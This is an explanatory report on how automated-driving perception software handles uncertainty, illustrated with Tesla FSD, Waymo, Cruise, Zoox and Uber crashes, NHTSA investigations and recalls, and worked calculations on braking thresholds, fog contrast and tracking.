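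NHTSA linked sudden braking by Zoox's fleet of only 258 vehicles to four rear-end crashes. Claims Journal (2025) reported that two of the injured people were motorcyclists and that one of the two situations that triggered the braking involved a cyclist in or near an adjacent crosswalk. The Tempe crash was almost the reverse, because Uber's software never predicted that Herzberg would cross.

The risk of being hit from behind depends on how much speed the car loses. Suppose a driver is following one second (20 metres) behind at 20 m/s and copies the car's braking 1.5 seconds later. The gap shrinks by 1.5 seconds multiplied by the speed lost. Slowing by 5 m/s (11 mph) shortens the gap by 7.5 metres, but a full stop would require a gap of 30 metres, so the cars would collide.

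Regulators are still gathering evidence on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. NHTSA asked for data on both when it proposed delaying the federal AEB standard in November 2026.

### Slowing down early

A gentle slowdown should require less confidence than a full stop because it does much less harm if it proves unnecessary. Under Tesla's 2016 plan, for example, the car would brake mildly at first and harder as its confidence rose, reaching full force at about 99.99% certainty of a collision. If 99.99% were the only threshold for braking, it would make sense only if a needless stop were about 10,000 times as bad as a missed hazard. It is less extreme as the top of a scale because the car would already have slowed by then, but it still seems very high for full braking.

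Uber's software could also slow the car gradually, but did so only after the one-second wait. If the SUV had instead started slowing at a mild 2 m/s² when it was 3.9 seconds from impact, it would have lost about 11 mph by the time the software detected the emergency. It would then have been about 26 metres from Herzberg and could have stopped in about 21 metres, within Uber's original limits, if it had braked without the one-second wait.

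But many Tesla owners complained about this kind of slowing, in which a car loses 11 mph in 2.7 seconds with nothing in the lane ahead. In the Lyft data, 2.1% of tracked road users changed class, so a car that passed 500 road users an hour in a city would slow down about ten times an hour if it did so for every object with an unstable label. A more practical rule would apply only to objects close to the car's path. Herzberg would have met that condition 3.9 seconds before impact, when her label had already changed twice and she had just stepped into the next lane.

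## Can a system tell that it cannot see well?

Slowing down for an uncertain object helps only if the software has registered an object. In low sun, fog or dust, a camera may pick up no trace of a car ahead, and the software's list of objects is then the same as on an empty road. Some vehicles therefore have a degradation detector, software that checks whether the sensors are working well enough to rely on. The largest US investigation of such a detector concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system that monitors the road using only cameras.

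### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened the investigation (PE24031) on 17 October 2024 because of four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), one crash killed a pedestrian and another injured someone. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002). By then it had counted nine crashes and one death, and the investigation covered about 3.2 million vehicles.

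NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports the findings so far. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either did not detect the conditions impairing its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. The agency does not say how many drivers got a late alert and how many got none. Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle in its path or never detected it. NHTSA doesn't say how many of these further crashes there were or whether they are among the nine crashes.

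The alleged defect has changed during the investigation. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) described it as a failure to fully detect reduced visibility or respond to it appropriately. In 2026 it became the degradation detector's failure to recognise a degraded state and warn the driver. The newer wording is less demanding, since Tesla might satisfy it with earlier and clearer alerts even if FSD drove no better in fog.

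### When "nothing detected" means little

How reassuring an empty list of objects should be depends on how likely the system was to detect an object if one was there. Let *p* be the probability that a stopped car is in the lane ahead and *d* the probability that the system detects such a car. If the system reports nothing, and false alarms are rare enough to ignore, Bayes' rule gives:

P(car | nothing detected) = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

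Suppose *p*, the chance that a stopped car is ahead, is 1 in 1,000. In clear weather the system detects 99% of stopped cars, so after an empty reading the chance that one is there falls to about 1 in 100,000. In heavy glare it detects only 30%, and the chance is about 1 in 1,400. The planning software receives the same empty list both times, but the chance of a missed car is about 70 times higher in glare. To distinguish the two cases, a degradation detector has to supply roughly an up-to-date estimate of *d*, the share of stopped cars the system detects.

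A driver can usually see fog or glare but cannot easily judge how it affects the cameras. For instance, lowering a sun visor reduces glare for the driver but not for a camera behind the windshield. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) notes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD's ability to respond to hazards, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

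### What the detector has to measure

An image can be good enough for steering but too poor for detecting a stopped car in time. If a driver takes 2.5 seconds to respond to an alert and then brakes at 7 m/s², the car travels 79 metres before it stops from 20 metres per second (45 mph), and 139 metres from 30 metres per second (67 mph). The cameras need to detect a stopped car from at least that far away.

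In fog, an object's contrast with its background falls with distance. Meteorologists commonly define visibility, *V*, as the distance at which a dark object keeps 5% of that contrast. At a distance *x*, the share that remains is 0.05^(*x*/*V*). The table applies this formula to fog with a visibility of 150 metres.

| Object | Distance | Contrast remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Lane markings used for steering | 20 m | 67% |
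| Stopped car, approached at 45 mph | 79 m | 21% |
| Stopped car, approached at 67 mph | 139 m | 6% |

The car could follow its lane smoothly in this fog, so its steering would not reveal a problem. A detector that checked only whether the cameras were blocked or the lane markings were visible would report no fault. The Ford's camera in the Philadelphia crash, for example, passed its self-checks but did not register the Elantra as a threat. The detector needs to estimate how far away the cameras can pick out a vehicle and compare that distance with the car's speed.

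Glare works differently because it adds stray light to the whole image. If the road has a brightness of 100 units and a car on it has a brightness of 70, the car is 30% darker than the road. If glare adds 400 units to both, the road is at 500 and the car at 470. The difference is still 30 units, but the car is now only 6% darker than the road.

Timing matters as much as range. If a car drives into a dust cloud at 45 mph with a stopped vehicle 120 metres ahead, it will reach that vehicle in 6 seconds. The driver needs 2.5 seconds to respond and must start braking about 1.4 seconds before the car would hit the vehicle. That leaves the system about 2 seconds to detect the dust and sound an alert. At 67 mph, even an instant alert would come about half a second too late. The car would have to slow down by itself, or the system would have to recognise the dust cloud before the car entered it.

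### Why it can fail silently

Driving software has no record of an object it never detected. It can more easily notice when it suddenly loses an object it was tracking, because a vehicle that disappears from an open stretch of lane suggests that the cameras have failed. NHTSA found that FSD sometimes lost track of a lead vehicle, which suggests that this kind of clue was available in some of the crashes.

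A second type of sensor can provide a check on the first. If radar registers a large object 80 metres ahead and the camera does not, the disagreement shows that one of them is wrong. Tesla gave up this check when it dropped radar. According to NHTSA, the company developed its degradation detector as part of that change and installed it on new and existing cars through a software update. The detector must therefore detect degradation from the cameras' own images. Several cameras facing the same low sun are likely to fail together, so comparing them with each other may not help much.

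During the first stage of the investigation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency calls particularly relevant to the limitations of a camera-only system. In July 2026 NHTSA requested the emails, meeting notes, test records and safety assessments behind it. Electrek (2026) considered this the request that stood out most. The document is not public. Its title suggests that somebody at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but it doesn't show whether radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

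The detector also needs a threshold, and setting it involves the same trade-off as setting the one for automatic braking. It is also harder, because an alert can be correct about the cameras and still seem pointless to the driver. If a stopped car is ahead 1 time in 1,000, as assumed earlier, 999 of every 1,000 correct glare alerts come when the lane ahead is empty. A developer may therefore be tempted to make these alerts less intrusive.

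In a 2024 update, Tesla made its "FSD Degraded" alert less intrusive by changing its colour from red to yellow and removing the chime. Without the chime, drivers notice the alert only if they are looking at the display. NHTSA has asked why Tesla made the change and whether it studied the effect on drivers' ability to recognise the need to take over. Tesla may have had a good reason, such as too many unnecessary chimes, but it has not given one publicly.

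### What NHTSA wants to know

The July 2026 letter contains 24 numbered requests, many of them about the quantities in the examples above. The table lists some of the technical ones.

| Information requested | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Time from an obstruction first coming into view to the system recognising it | Whether the detector is fast enough at highway speed |
| Time from recognition to the driver alert, and from the alert to FSD switching off | How long the driver has to take over |
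| Maximum distances for detecting and for classifying objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare | Whether FSD can recognise a hazard within the distance needed to stop |
| Confidence value that triggers each alert | How much degradation the system accepts before warning the driver |
| Correct and incorrect results, both positive and negative, for two versions of the detector | How often it misses poor visibility or reports it needlessly |
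| Number of fog, glare and dust examples in the training and test data | Whether the developers prepared it for the conditions in the crashes |

NHTSA asks for the detection and classification distances separately, and they can differ widely. A camera might pick up a dark patch at 120 metres but identify it as a vehicle only at 60. If FSD slows down only for identified vehicles, the classification distance determines how much room it has to slow down.

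The letter also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. That may be the hardest request to answer, because ordinary operation doesn't reveal those conditions. Tesla would have to compare the detector's output with an independent record of the weather, or have people review video in which the detector reported no problem.

The same difficulty affects the crash count. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying relevant crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. If Tesla searched its records for crashes with a visibility alert, for example, it would find those where the detector had worked and miss those where it had failed. NHTSA's 2024 definition of a relevant crash covered poor visibility detected by the vehicle or alleged by a customer. The 2026 definition adds poor visibility identified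 in a later assessment of the crash.

NHTSA also quotes fifteen public statements, mostly posts on X by Tesla or its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each matches what FSD can do. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by saying it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believed these statements would have little reason to take over in poor visibility unless the car warned them.

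The agency has also asked for details of every change since April 2023 that aimed to reduce false detections and needless slowing (phantom braking) in poor visibility, including whether each change made FSD miss more real hazards.

### Tesla's updates and replies

Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation detector the next day. Tesla estimates that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if it had been installed. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and it was concerned about both the original and updated versions. It also planned to analyse six more recent incidents.

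On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla described a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting", which NHTSA summarises as eliminating the degradation that glare causes. NHTSA has asked for a technical description and for the hardware and software versions that use it. If the term means that the software works from the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed image, it could well help, because raw readings preserve small differences in very bright areas that ordinary processing can discard.

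Using raw readings does not remove the stray light, though. The random variation in a photon count grows with the square root of the count. In the earlier glare example, stray light made the image five times as bright, so the random variation would be about 2.2 times as large while the difference between the car and the road stayed the same. A pixel that has reached its maximum reading holds no information about the car. In fog or dust, the main problem is that less light from the car reaches the camera, and counting photons does not change that.

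Most of Tesla's technical case remains confidential. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold data on eight incidents, arguing that publication would reveal how its software works, what data its cars record and how it investigates incidents. It had made a similar request in December 2025 for data on 22 incidents. One earlier set of answers has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for the entire response, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

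Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. On 5 August the company asked for six more weeks on eight of the 24 requests, including those about "Radar Saves Us", photon counting, driver alerts and the individual crashes. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for those eight to 23 September. By early December the agency had neither closed the investigation nor announced a recall.

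### Flashing emergency lights

Bright lights on the road can also disturb a camera. *PaniCar* (2025), by researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev and Fujitsu, studied whether this could make object detectors miss emergency vehicles. In one experiment, the researchers mounted emergency lights on the roof of a grey Ford Fiesta and filmed it from five metres away with a Samsung phone, with the lights off and then with them on. They varied the surrounding light and ran four object detectors on the images.

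All four detectors' confidence that the object was a car stayed high as long as there was enough surrounding light or the emergency lights were off. Their confidence varied more widely when it was dark and the emergency lights were on. The car, camera and distance were the same with the lights on and off, so the flashing lights probably caused the difference.

Fluctuating confidence can keep a system from tracking an object even when the average confidence is high enough for detection. In a hypothetical example, a detector's score for a parked police car alternates between 0.8 and 0.3 as the car's lights flash twice a second. The average is 0.55, above the detection threshold of 0.5. But at ten readings a second, each high phase lasts only two or three readings, so a tracker that needs four detections in a row to start a track will never start one. A tracker that needs four detections among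 the last ten readings would start one within a second.

This is a possible mechanism for the crashes at emergency scenes that led NHTSA to investigate Tesla's Autopilot, but nobody has established that it caused them. The experiment used a phone and general-purpose detectors, not Tesla's cameras and software. At five metres a car fills much of the image, but a driver-assistance system at highway speed must recognise it from more than ten times as far away, where it covers fewer pixels and its lights look dimmer. The effect could be stronger or weaker at that distance. The researchers also examined distance, camera settings and the vehicle's colour and orientation, and those results could help to show how the effect changes, but only for the equipment they used.

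A simpler explanation is that these systems may fail to respond to stopped vehicles in general. The two Fords in the NTSB's investigation hit ordinary stopped cars with no emergency lights, so this kind of failure doesn't require flashing lights. If flashing lights make it worse, cars should hit emergency vehicles disproportionately often in the dark with their lights on, after allowing for how often cars pass them in each condition. NHTSA's published summary of the Autopilot crashes doesn't include the figures needed to check this. Daytime crashes would need another explanation in any case, since the detectors' confidence stayed high in good light.

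### Reflective clothing

A detector can also fail when the image has plenty of contrast. Retroreflective strips send light back towards its source, which makes the wearer stand out in headlights. The IIHS tested whether they also help pedestrian AEB. According to Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025), the question matters because earlier research by the institute found that these systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but make almost no difference on dark roads, and most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

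Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested a 2023 Honda CR-V, a 2023 Mazda CX-5 and a 2023 Subaru Forester. Each approached at 25 mph while an adult-sized dummy crossed the road. The researchers varied the street lighting and the dummy's clothing across repeated runs. The outfits included plain black clothing and black clothing with reflective strips. The Honda and Mazda did worst. Streetsblog USA's *Alarming Report Shows that Two Auto-Braking Systems Can’t See People* (2025) called the strips useless for making a pedestrian visible to those two systems.

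At 25 mph the systems did not need to see far ahead, and the reflective strips were well within range of the headlights. A plausible explanation is that the strips are so much brighter than the dark clothing around them that the camera records a few bright bars instead of a person's outline. A classifier trained mostly on people in ordinary clothes may not recognise that pattern. The reflected light could also overexpose part of the image.

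If the pattern is the problem, a degradation detector like the one Tesla uses for fog and glare would not help. The air and lens are clear, so the detector could correctly report good visibility while the classifier missed the pedestrian. Catching this failure would require a measure of how far the image differs from the training data, or a second sensor such as lidar that can register a solid object without recognising it as a person. The Subaru's results show that production cars can do better in these conditions, but a test of three models does not show which part of its design made the difference.

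### From a test to a particular crash

Under narrow assumptions, test results can support an estimate about a real crash. Suppose a car fails to brake for a dummy in 20% of runs when the dummy wears plain dark clothing, and in 90% when it wears reflective strips. If the strips never improve detection, the car would have braked without them in 70 of every 90 failures with strips. If a car of the same model hit a pedestrian wearing similar strips, an investigator could then estimate a chance of about 78% that it would have braked without them.

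This calculation works only if the test matches the crash on the factors that affect detection, such as speed, lighting, the pedestrian's movement and the software version. A software update alone can make the rates obsolete. The *PaniCar* experiment with the Fiesta can't be used even for this calculation, because it measured detectors' confidence, not how often a car failed to brake.

Running a detector on video from the crash itself removes some of these differences, but the result depends on which detector and which video are used. If a different detector finds the other vehicle, the image held enough information to detect it, but the car's own software may not have used that information. Dashcam footage may also differ in exposure and compression from the images the software received. The most informative test would run the original software on the original camera data and compare its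 output with the car's log. Testing a newer version of the software would instead show whether an update would have helped.

NHTSA has asked Tesla for material that could support such a comparison for each crash: the software version, the car's data logs, video with and without the software's annotations, a record of visibility alerts, and a reconstruction of what the driver's display would have shown. It also asked Tesla to assess whether photon counting would have improved detection. These were among the answers due on 23 September.

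## How can a driverless car track an object and still be wrong about it?

A driverless car can detect an object, follow it from scan to scan and still hit it, because the software can misjudge what the object will do next or how much harm a collision would cause. No one is at the wheel to correct these errors. Most of the public evidence comes from recall reports that companies file with NHTSA. These reports are short and contain no sensor logs, and Waymo gave no cause for the defect in four of them between 2024 and 2026.

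In most of these cases, the software relied on an assumption that nearly always holds, for example, that the back half of a bus follows the front half. Sensor data then contradicted the assumption, but the software did not revise it in time.

### Cruise and the articulated bus

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Chevrolet Bolt run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit the back of an articulated San Francisco city bus, which had two rigid sections joined by a pivot. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed that April, the software detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop ahead of the car. The rear section then blocked the car's view of the front section, and the bus slowed. The software predicted that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would move with it, so the car braked too late. Autoblog (2023) reported that the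 car was travelling at about 10 mph and that the crash caused moderate damage and no injuries.

The assumption that the two sections move together was correct, but the car wrongly prioritized an outdated estimate of the front section's motion over its current view of the rear. Because the sections are joined, the slowing of the rear was good evidence that the front had slowed.

Trackers routinely calculate the residual, which is the difference between an object's predicted position and its measured position in the next scan. Suppose the bus slowed at 1.5 m/s² while the software predicted a constant speed. The prediction would be wrong by 0.75 metres after one second and 3 metres after two. If each measured position has an error of about 0.2 metres, the residual after one second is nearly four times that error, which is hard to dismiss as noise.

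Cruise did not explain why this mismatch did not lead the software to correct its forecast. Perhaps the software updated the position of the rear section with every scan but based each new forecast on the expected movement of the front. It would then have located the bus correctly throughout but kept predicting that the bus was about to move on.

Cruise traced the error to a software release of 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash. It updated all 300 affected vehicles on 25 March and determined that the error would not recur.

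### Waymo and the towed pickup

On 11 December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards along a shared centre turn lane, and part of the pickup stuck out into the travel lane to the right. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the first car approached from behind in the travel lane, and its front left corner touched the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a second Waymo hit the pickup in much the same way. Both contacts were at low relative speed and injured nobody.

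The pickup's rearmost axle was turned at a large angle. Since the pickup was facing backwards, this was presumably its front axle, with the wheels steered to one side. The pickup therefore travelled at a constant angle to the tow truck instead of falling in behind it as a trailer would. In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo blamed the wrong prediction of the pickup's motion on a "persistent orientation mismatch".

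Waymo has not published what its software predicted. The software may have predicted that the pickup would swing in behind the tow truck and clear the lane, or that it would travel in the direction its body was pointing. Either prediction would be right for nearly every vehicle on the road. But if a vehicle moves at 10 metres per second and its body points 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, a forecast based on its heading will be off by almost 7 metres to the side, or nearly two lanes, after two seconds. Tracking the vehicle for those two seconds would show that it had stayed in its lane.

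Waymo called the configuration exceptionally rare, and it probably is, but its rarity doesn't show how often the software failed when it encountered such a truck. Both cars known to have come up behind the pickup in its lane hit it. Others may have passed it safely without appearing in the recall report, but two collisions within a few minutes suggest that the error was highly repeatable. Two cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake, whereas a second human driver might well have avoided a truck that the first one hit, because people differ in their habits and eyesight.

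Waymo began updating its cars on 20 December and finished on 12 January 2024. The recall covered 444 vehicles.

### Zoox and the car that stopped

On 8 April 2025, an unoccupied robotaxi operated by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the robotaxi slowed and steered right because it predicted that the car would go ahead, but the other driver stopped to let it pass. Nobody was injured. Zoox had recalled its software in March over sudden braking, an almost opposite mistake.

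The error could arise when a car edged out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stopped. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) calls the result an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would enter the lane. A creeping car is ambiguous because drivers edge forward both to pull out and to get a better view. Suppose 40% of such drivers stop, but the software estimates the chance at 5%. If the robotaxi's planned path is safe only when the other car keeps moving, the software underestimates the path's risk by a factor of eight.

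Uber's software had made the reverse error at Tempe, treating a walking pedestrian as stationary and planning to steer around her. In both crashes, the plan depended on a gap that the other person's actual behaviour would close.

Zoox found through simulation and analysis that the problem occurred only above 40 mph. This is likely because at lower speeds the robotaxi could still stop in time after the other car halted.

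Zoox suspended all driverless operations after the crash. Two days later it resumed them in areas where the top speed was below 40 mph, and by 17 April it had updated every vehicle on public roads. The recall covered 270 vehicles, including test vehicles with human drivers.

### Utility poles, gates and chains

A car can also estimate an object's position and motion correctly but misjudge how much it matters. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision was possible if the perception system gave a pole in the car's path a low "damage score". Waymo did not define the term, but the score is presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting an object would cause.

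A driverless car needs an estimate of this kind, or it would stop for every plastic bag. Suppose the software rates potential damage from 0 to 1, multiplies the rating by the probability that the object is really there, and avoids the object if the result exceeds 0.1. The car won't avoid a bag rated 0.02, even if the software is certain the bag is there. It will avoid a pole rated 0.9 once the software is just over 11% sure the pole is there. But if the software also rates the pole 0.02, the car won't avoid it, however certain the software is that it is there.

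The map should have provided a second safeguard. Waymo's mapping standard called for a hard road edge between a pole and the drivable surface, but the map had none at that point. According to the recall report, the collision also required that nothing else near the pole would cause the car to steer away.

Later movement could contradict the predictions about the bus and the pickup, but not the pole's low score, because the pole was stationary. Further scans would confirm the pole's position but would not show how solid it was unless the software also used its shape or height. Waymo changed both the software's response to poles and the map, and all 672 affected vehicles had both updates by 6 June. The software change matters more for poles that future maps leave out.

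Waymo's collisions with gates and chains are harder to interpret. NHTSA asked about seven of them in an investigation it opened in May 2024, and Waymo later reported nine more. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the 16 collisions to how the system detected the objects or how it responded to them, but doesn't specify which applied to each. Some may therefore have been ordinary missed detections.

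A chain across a driveway is difficult for lidar to detect. Laser beams 0.2 degrees apart are about 7 centimetres apart at a distance of 20 metres, so a chain 2 centimetres thick can hang between them. The beams that miss the chain reach the road behind it. A return from the road normally means that the space in front is empty, but here it shows only that the beam's own path is clear, and the chain hangs a few centimetres above that path.

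None of the 16 collisions injured anyone. Waymo was already working on the problem when NHTSA opened its investigation, and released the software it counts as the remedy on 7 November 2024. The last of the 16 collisions was on 11 December, about two weeks before the whole fleet had the update. Waymo wrote that the new software made such collisions much less likely, but did not say it eliminated them. The recall covered 1,212 vehicles.

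### The parked bicycle in Eiheiji

On 29 October 2023, a Level 4 vehicle carrying four passengers in Eiheiji, a town in Japan's Fukui Prefecture, hit the pedal of a parked bicycle at about 4 km/h. Nobody was hurt. The Japan Times (2023), citing the town's report, wrote that the vehicle's camera had failed to recognise the bicycle but its separate sensor unit had recognised it. The vehicle stopped only after it detected the contact.

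The outcome suggests that the software would not stop for the bicycle based on the sensor unit's data alone. Requiring sensors to agree can prevent needless braking, as it does in driver-assistance systems on highways, but there is much less reason for it at walking pace. Even gentle braking at 2 m/s² stops a vehicle travelling at 4 km/h in about 30 centimetres, and a needless stop delays the trip by only a few seconds. The vehicle could have stopped whenever either sensor detected an obstacle, then checked again.

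The town suspended the service, which Arab News Japan reported resumed in March 2024 after measures to improve the vehicles' visual recognition. Neither news report explains why the camera failed to recognise the bicycle.

### Flood water in 2026

In a more recent Waymo recall, the software did recognise a possible danger. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo came to impassable flood water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected flood water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on.

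The software made this error even though it had detected the uncertainty and slowed the car in response. Slowing down helps less with water than with many other uncertain hazards, because the depth may not be detectable until the car is in the water.

On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted when and where its cars could drive, to keep them off faster roads likely to flood. This first remedy did not change what the cars could perceive. Waymo was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report on 6 May, which covered 3,791 vehicles.

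### Cruise's pedestrian crash in San Francisco

The most serious of the driverless crashes happened at 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco. A human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and an attached technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent had access to the car's recorded data and found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. But it relied on material from Cruise, which blacked out much of the analysis before publication. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) noted that Exponent is known for working with defendants. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*,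 Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from the two documents and advised readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

The table gives the main events relative to the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Seconds | Event | Cruise software |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | Pedestrian walks towards the junction | Begins tracking her, with the correct label |
| −7.9 to −5.3 | She crosses the Cruise car's lane ahead of it | Predicts that she will clear the lane; accelerates from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
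| −4.7 | She pauses in the Nissan's lane | Has just predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could meet |
| −2.9 | Nissan hits her at about 22 mph | Predicts that neither will enter the Cruise car's lane |
| −2.0 | Nissan is carrying her | Loses her track; labels and tracking become intermittent |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | Does not brake |
| −0.25 | Cruise car is travelling at 19.1 mph | Orders braking and steering |
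| 0 | Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph | Registers a side collision |
| 1.78 | Cruise car stops | – |
| 1.83 | Cruise car moves off, dragging her | Begins to pull over |
| 5.8 | Wheel speeds no longer match | Orders a stop |
| 8.8 | Cruise car comes to rest | – |

### Two predicted paths that met

The Cruise car's software made good forecasts until the Nissan hit the pedestrian. It correctly predicted that she would leave the Cruise car's lane, and by 4.8 seconds before the second impact, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But it compared each path only with the Cruise car's own path, and Exponent found that it did not account for the possibility that the Nissan would hit her.

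Checking only for collisions with the car's own path saves a lot of computation. With 50 road users nearby, the software has 50 paths to compare with its own, but there are 1,225 pairs of road users that might collide with each other, most of them irrelevant to the car. The shortcut assumes that a collision between two others won't enter the car's path. That assumption is much less safe when the collision happens in the next lane, a few feet ahead.

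Koopman also criticised the car's acceleration while the pedestrian was still crossing. The forecast correctly had her clear in time, but relying on it so heavily left the car less time to react if something unexpected happened.

### How the software lost the pedestrian

The Nissan hit the pedestrian and carried her on its hood before she tumbled onto its roof. Within a second, the software was identifying and tracking her only intermittently. The published analysis does not explain in detail why the tracking failed, but a person moving at a car's speed, in an unusual posture and in contact with a vehicle, would be hard to match to a standing pedestrian's track. The software had followed her for more than half a minute, but by the time it braked, it was responding to an unidentified object in the space ahead.

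Koopman calls this a "vanishing pedestrian". He argues that the software should not have discarded the information that someone was nearby just because it could no longer track her. The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn’t Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian* (2024) compares the failure to a lack of object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. It also reproduces answers that Cruise had prepared for the media, including that the car "detected the pedestrian at all times". This is consistent with Exponent's account only if "detected" means that the sensors registered something where she was, not that the software kept identifying her.

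Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided hitting her if it had ordered braking no later than 0.78 seconds before impact. She landed in its lane at that moment, so software that waited for her to land had no time left to decide. Exponent also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable "even if the ADS had reacted" to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with its own calculation, because the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, which left the software 2.1 seconds to decide to brake and still stop in time.

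Exponent's conclusion about a human driver is more convincing. Exponent assumed that people take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop, so even the fastest driver in that range would have needed 3.1 seconds.

### A frontal impact registered as a side impact

After a collision, Cruise's software chose between staying put and pulling out of traffic based partly on what the car had hit and which side of the car had made contact. It determined the side from the object's tracked position just before impact.

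The tracked position is normally reliable, because an object tracked directly in front of the car will usually hit the front. But the pedestrian was lying on the road so close that the car's body blocked most of the lidar's view of her. Only one raised leg was visible, bent out towards the next lane. The resulting track placed her beside the car, although the front bumper had hit her. The software therefore registered a side collision, which it treated as less severe, and commanded the car to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

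At this stage of the San Francisco crash, Cruise's collision software treated anything other than a vehicle or large object as a vulnerable person, so an unidentified object got the same response as a pedestrian. Unstable classification therefore did not cause this decision, but the software had the wrong position. Uber's software, by contrast, had located Herzberg correctly but changed her label.

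### Why the car moved again

The car still should not have had to move to pull over, because it had stopped in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end. But its map labelled the edge of that lane incorrectly, so the software did not accept the location. According to Exponent, the car would probably have stayed where it was if it had interpreted the impact correctly or if its map had been correct.

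The car stood still for only about 0.05 seconds. A sensor that scans ten times a second might not complete a new scan in that time. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already moving. Koopman argues that it should have waited for their approval.

Several signals did not fit a minor side collision. The left front wheel ran over the pedestrian 0.23 seconds after impact and triggered the antilock brakes. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs until the car stopped. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. About two seconds after the car moved off, her body resisted its motion enough to trigger the traction control.

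The car finally stopped because its software made a second wrong diagnosis. The left rear wheel was turning on the pedestrian's leg at a different speed from the other wheels, and the software attributed the difference to a failed wheel-speed sensor. According to a passage of the Quinn Emanuel report quoted by The Autopian, the car could otherwise have driven up to 100 feet in search of a place to stop. Stopping for the supposed sensor fault therefore limited the harm.

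### What Cruise's recall covered

Some of Cruise's safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve how the cars detected pedestrians close to or underneath them. Chief executive Kyle Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", and Cruise kept operating. California suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October, in part because the company had not fully disclosed the dragging, and Cruise paused its driverless cars nationwide on 26 October.

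Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed on 2 November, covered 950 vehicles and addressed only how the software selects a response after a collision. Cruise wrote that with the update, the car would have stayed where it stopped. In the filing, Cruise announced no change to the tracking that had lost the pedestrian, or to the way the software ignored collisions between other road users.

Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over 5 million miles in total. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance is about 39% if they occur once every 10 million miles, and about 5% if they occur once every 100 million. A single crash is weak evidence, but it favours the higher rate.

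NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2023 into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians in the road, after two reported crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. It closed the investigation because of the recall, although the recall dealt only with what a car did after hitting someone.

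## Would better handling of uncertainty have prevented these crashes?

Volvo, Uber and Tesla have each estimated how other software would have performed in some of these crashes. Each company assessed its own product, and none tested the effect of better uncertainty handling on its own. Researchers have also proposed checks that run while a car is driving and raise an alarm when its perception software is probably wrong. The published crash logs are detailed enough to estimate when some of these alarms would have gone off.

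### Volvo's simulation of its disabled brakes

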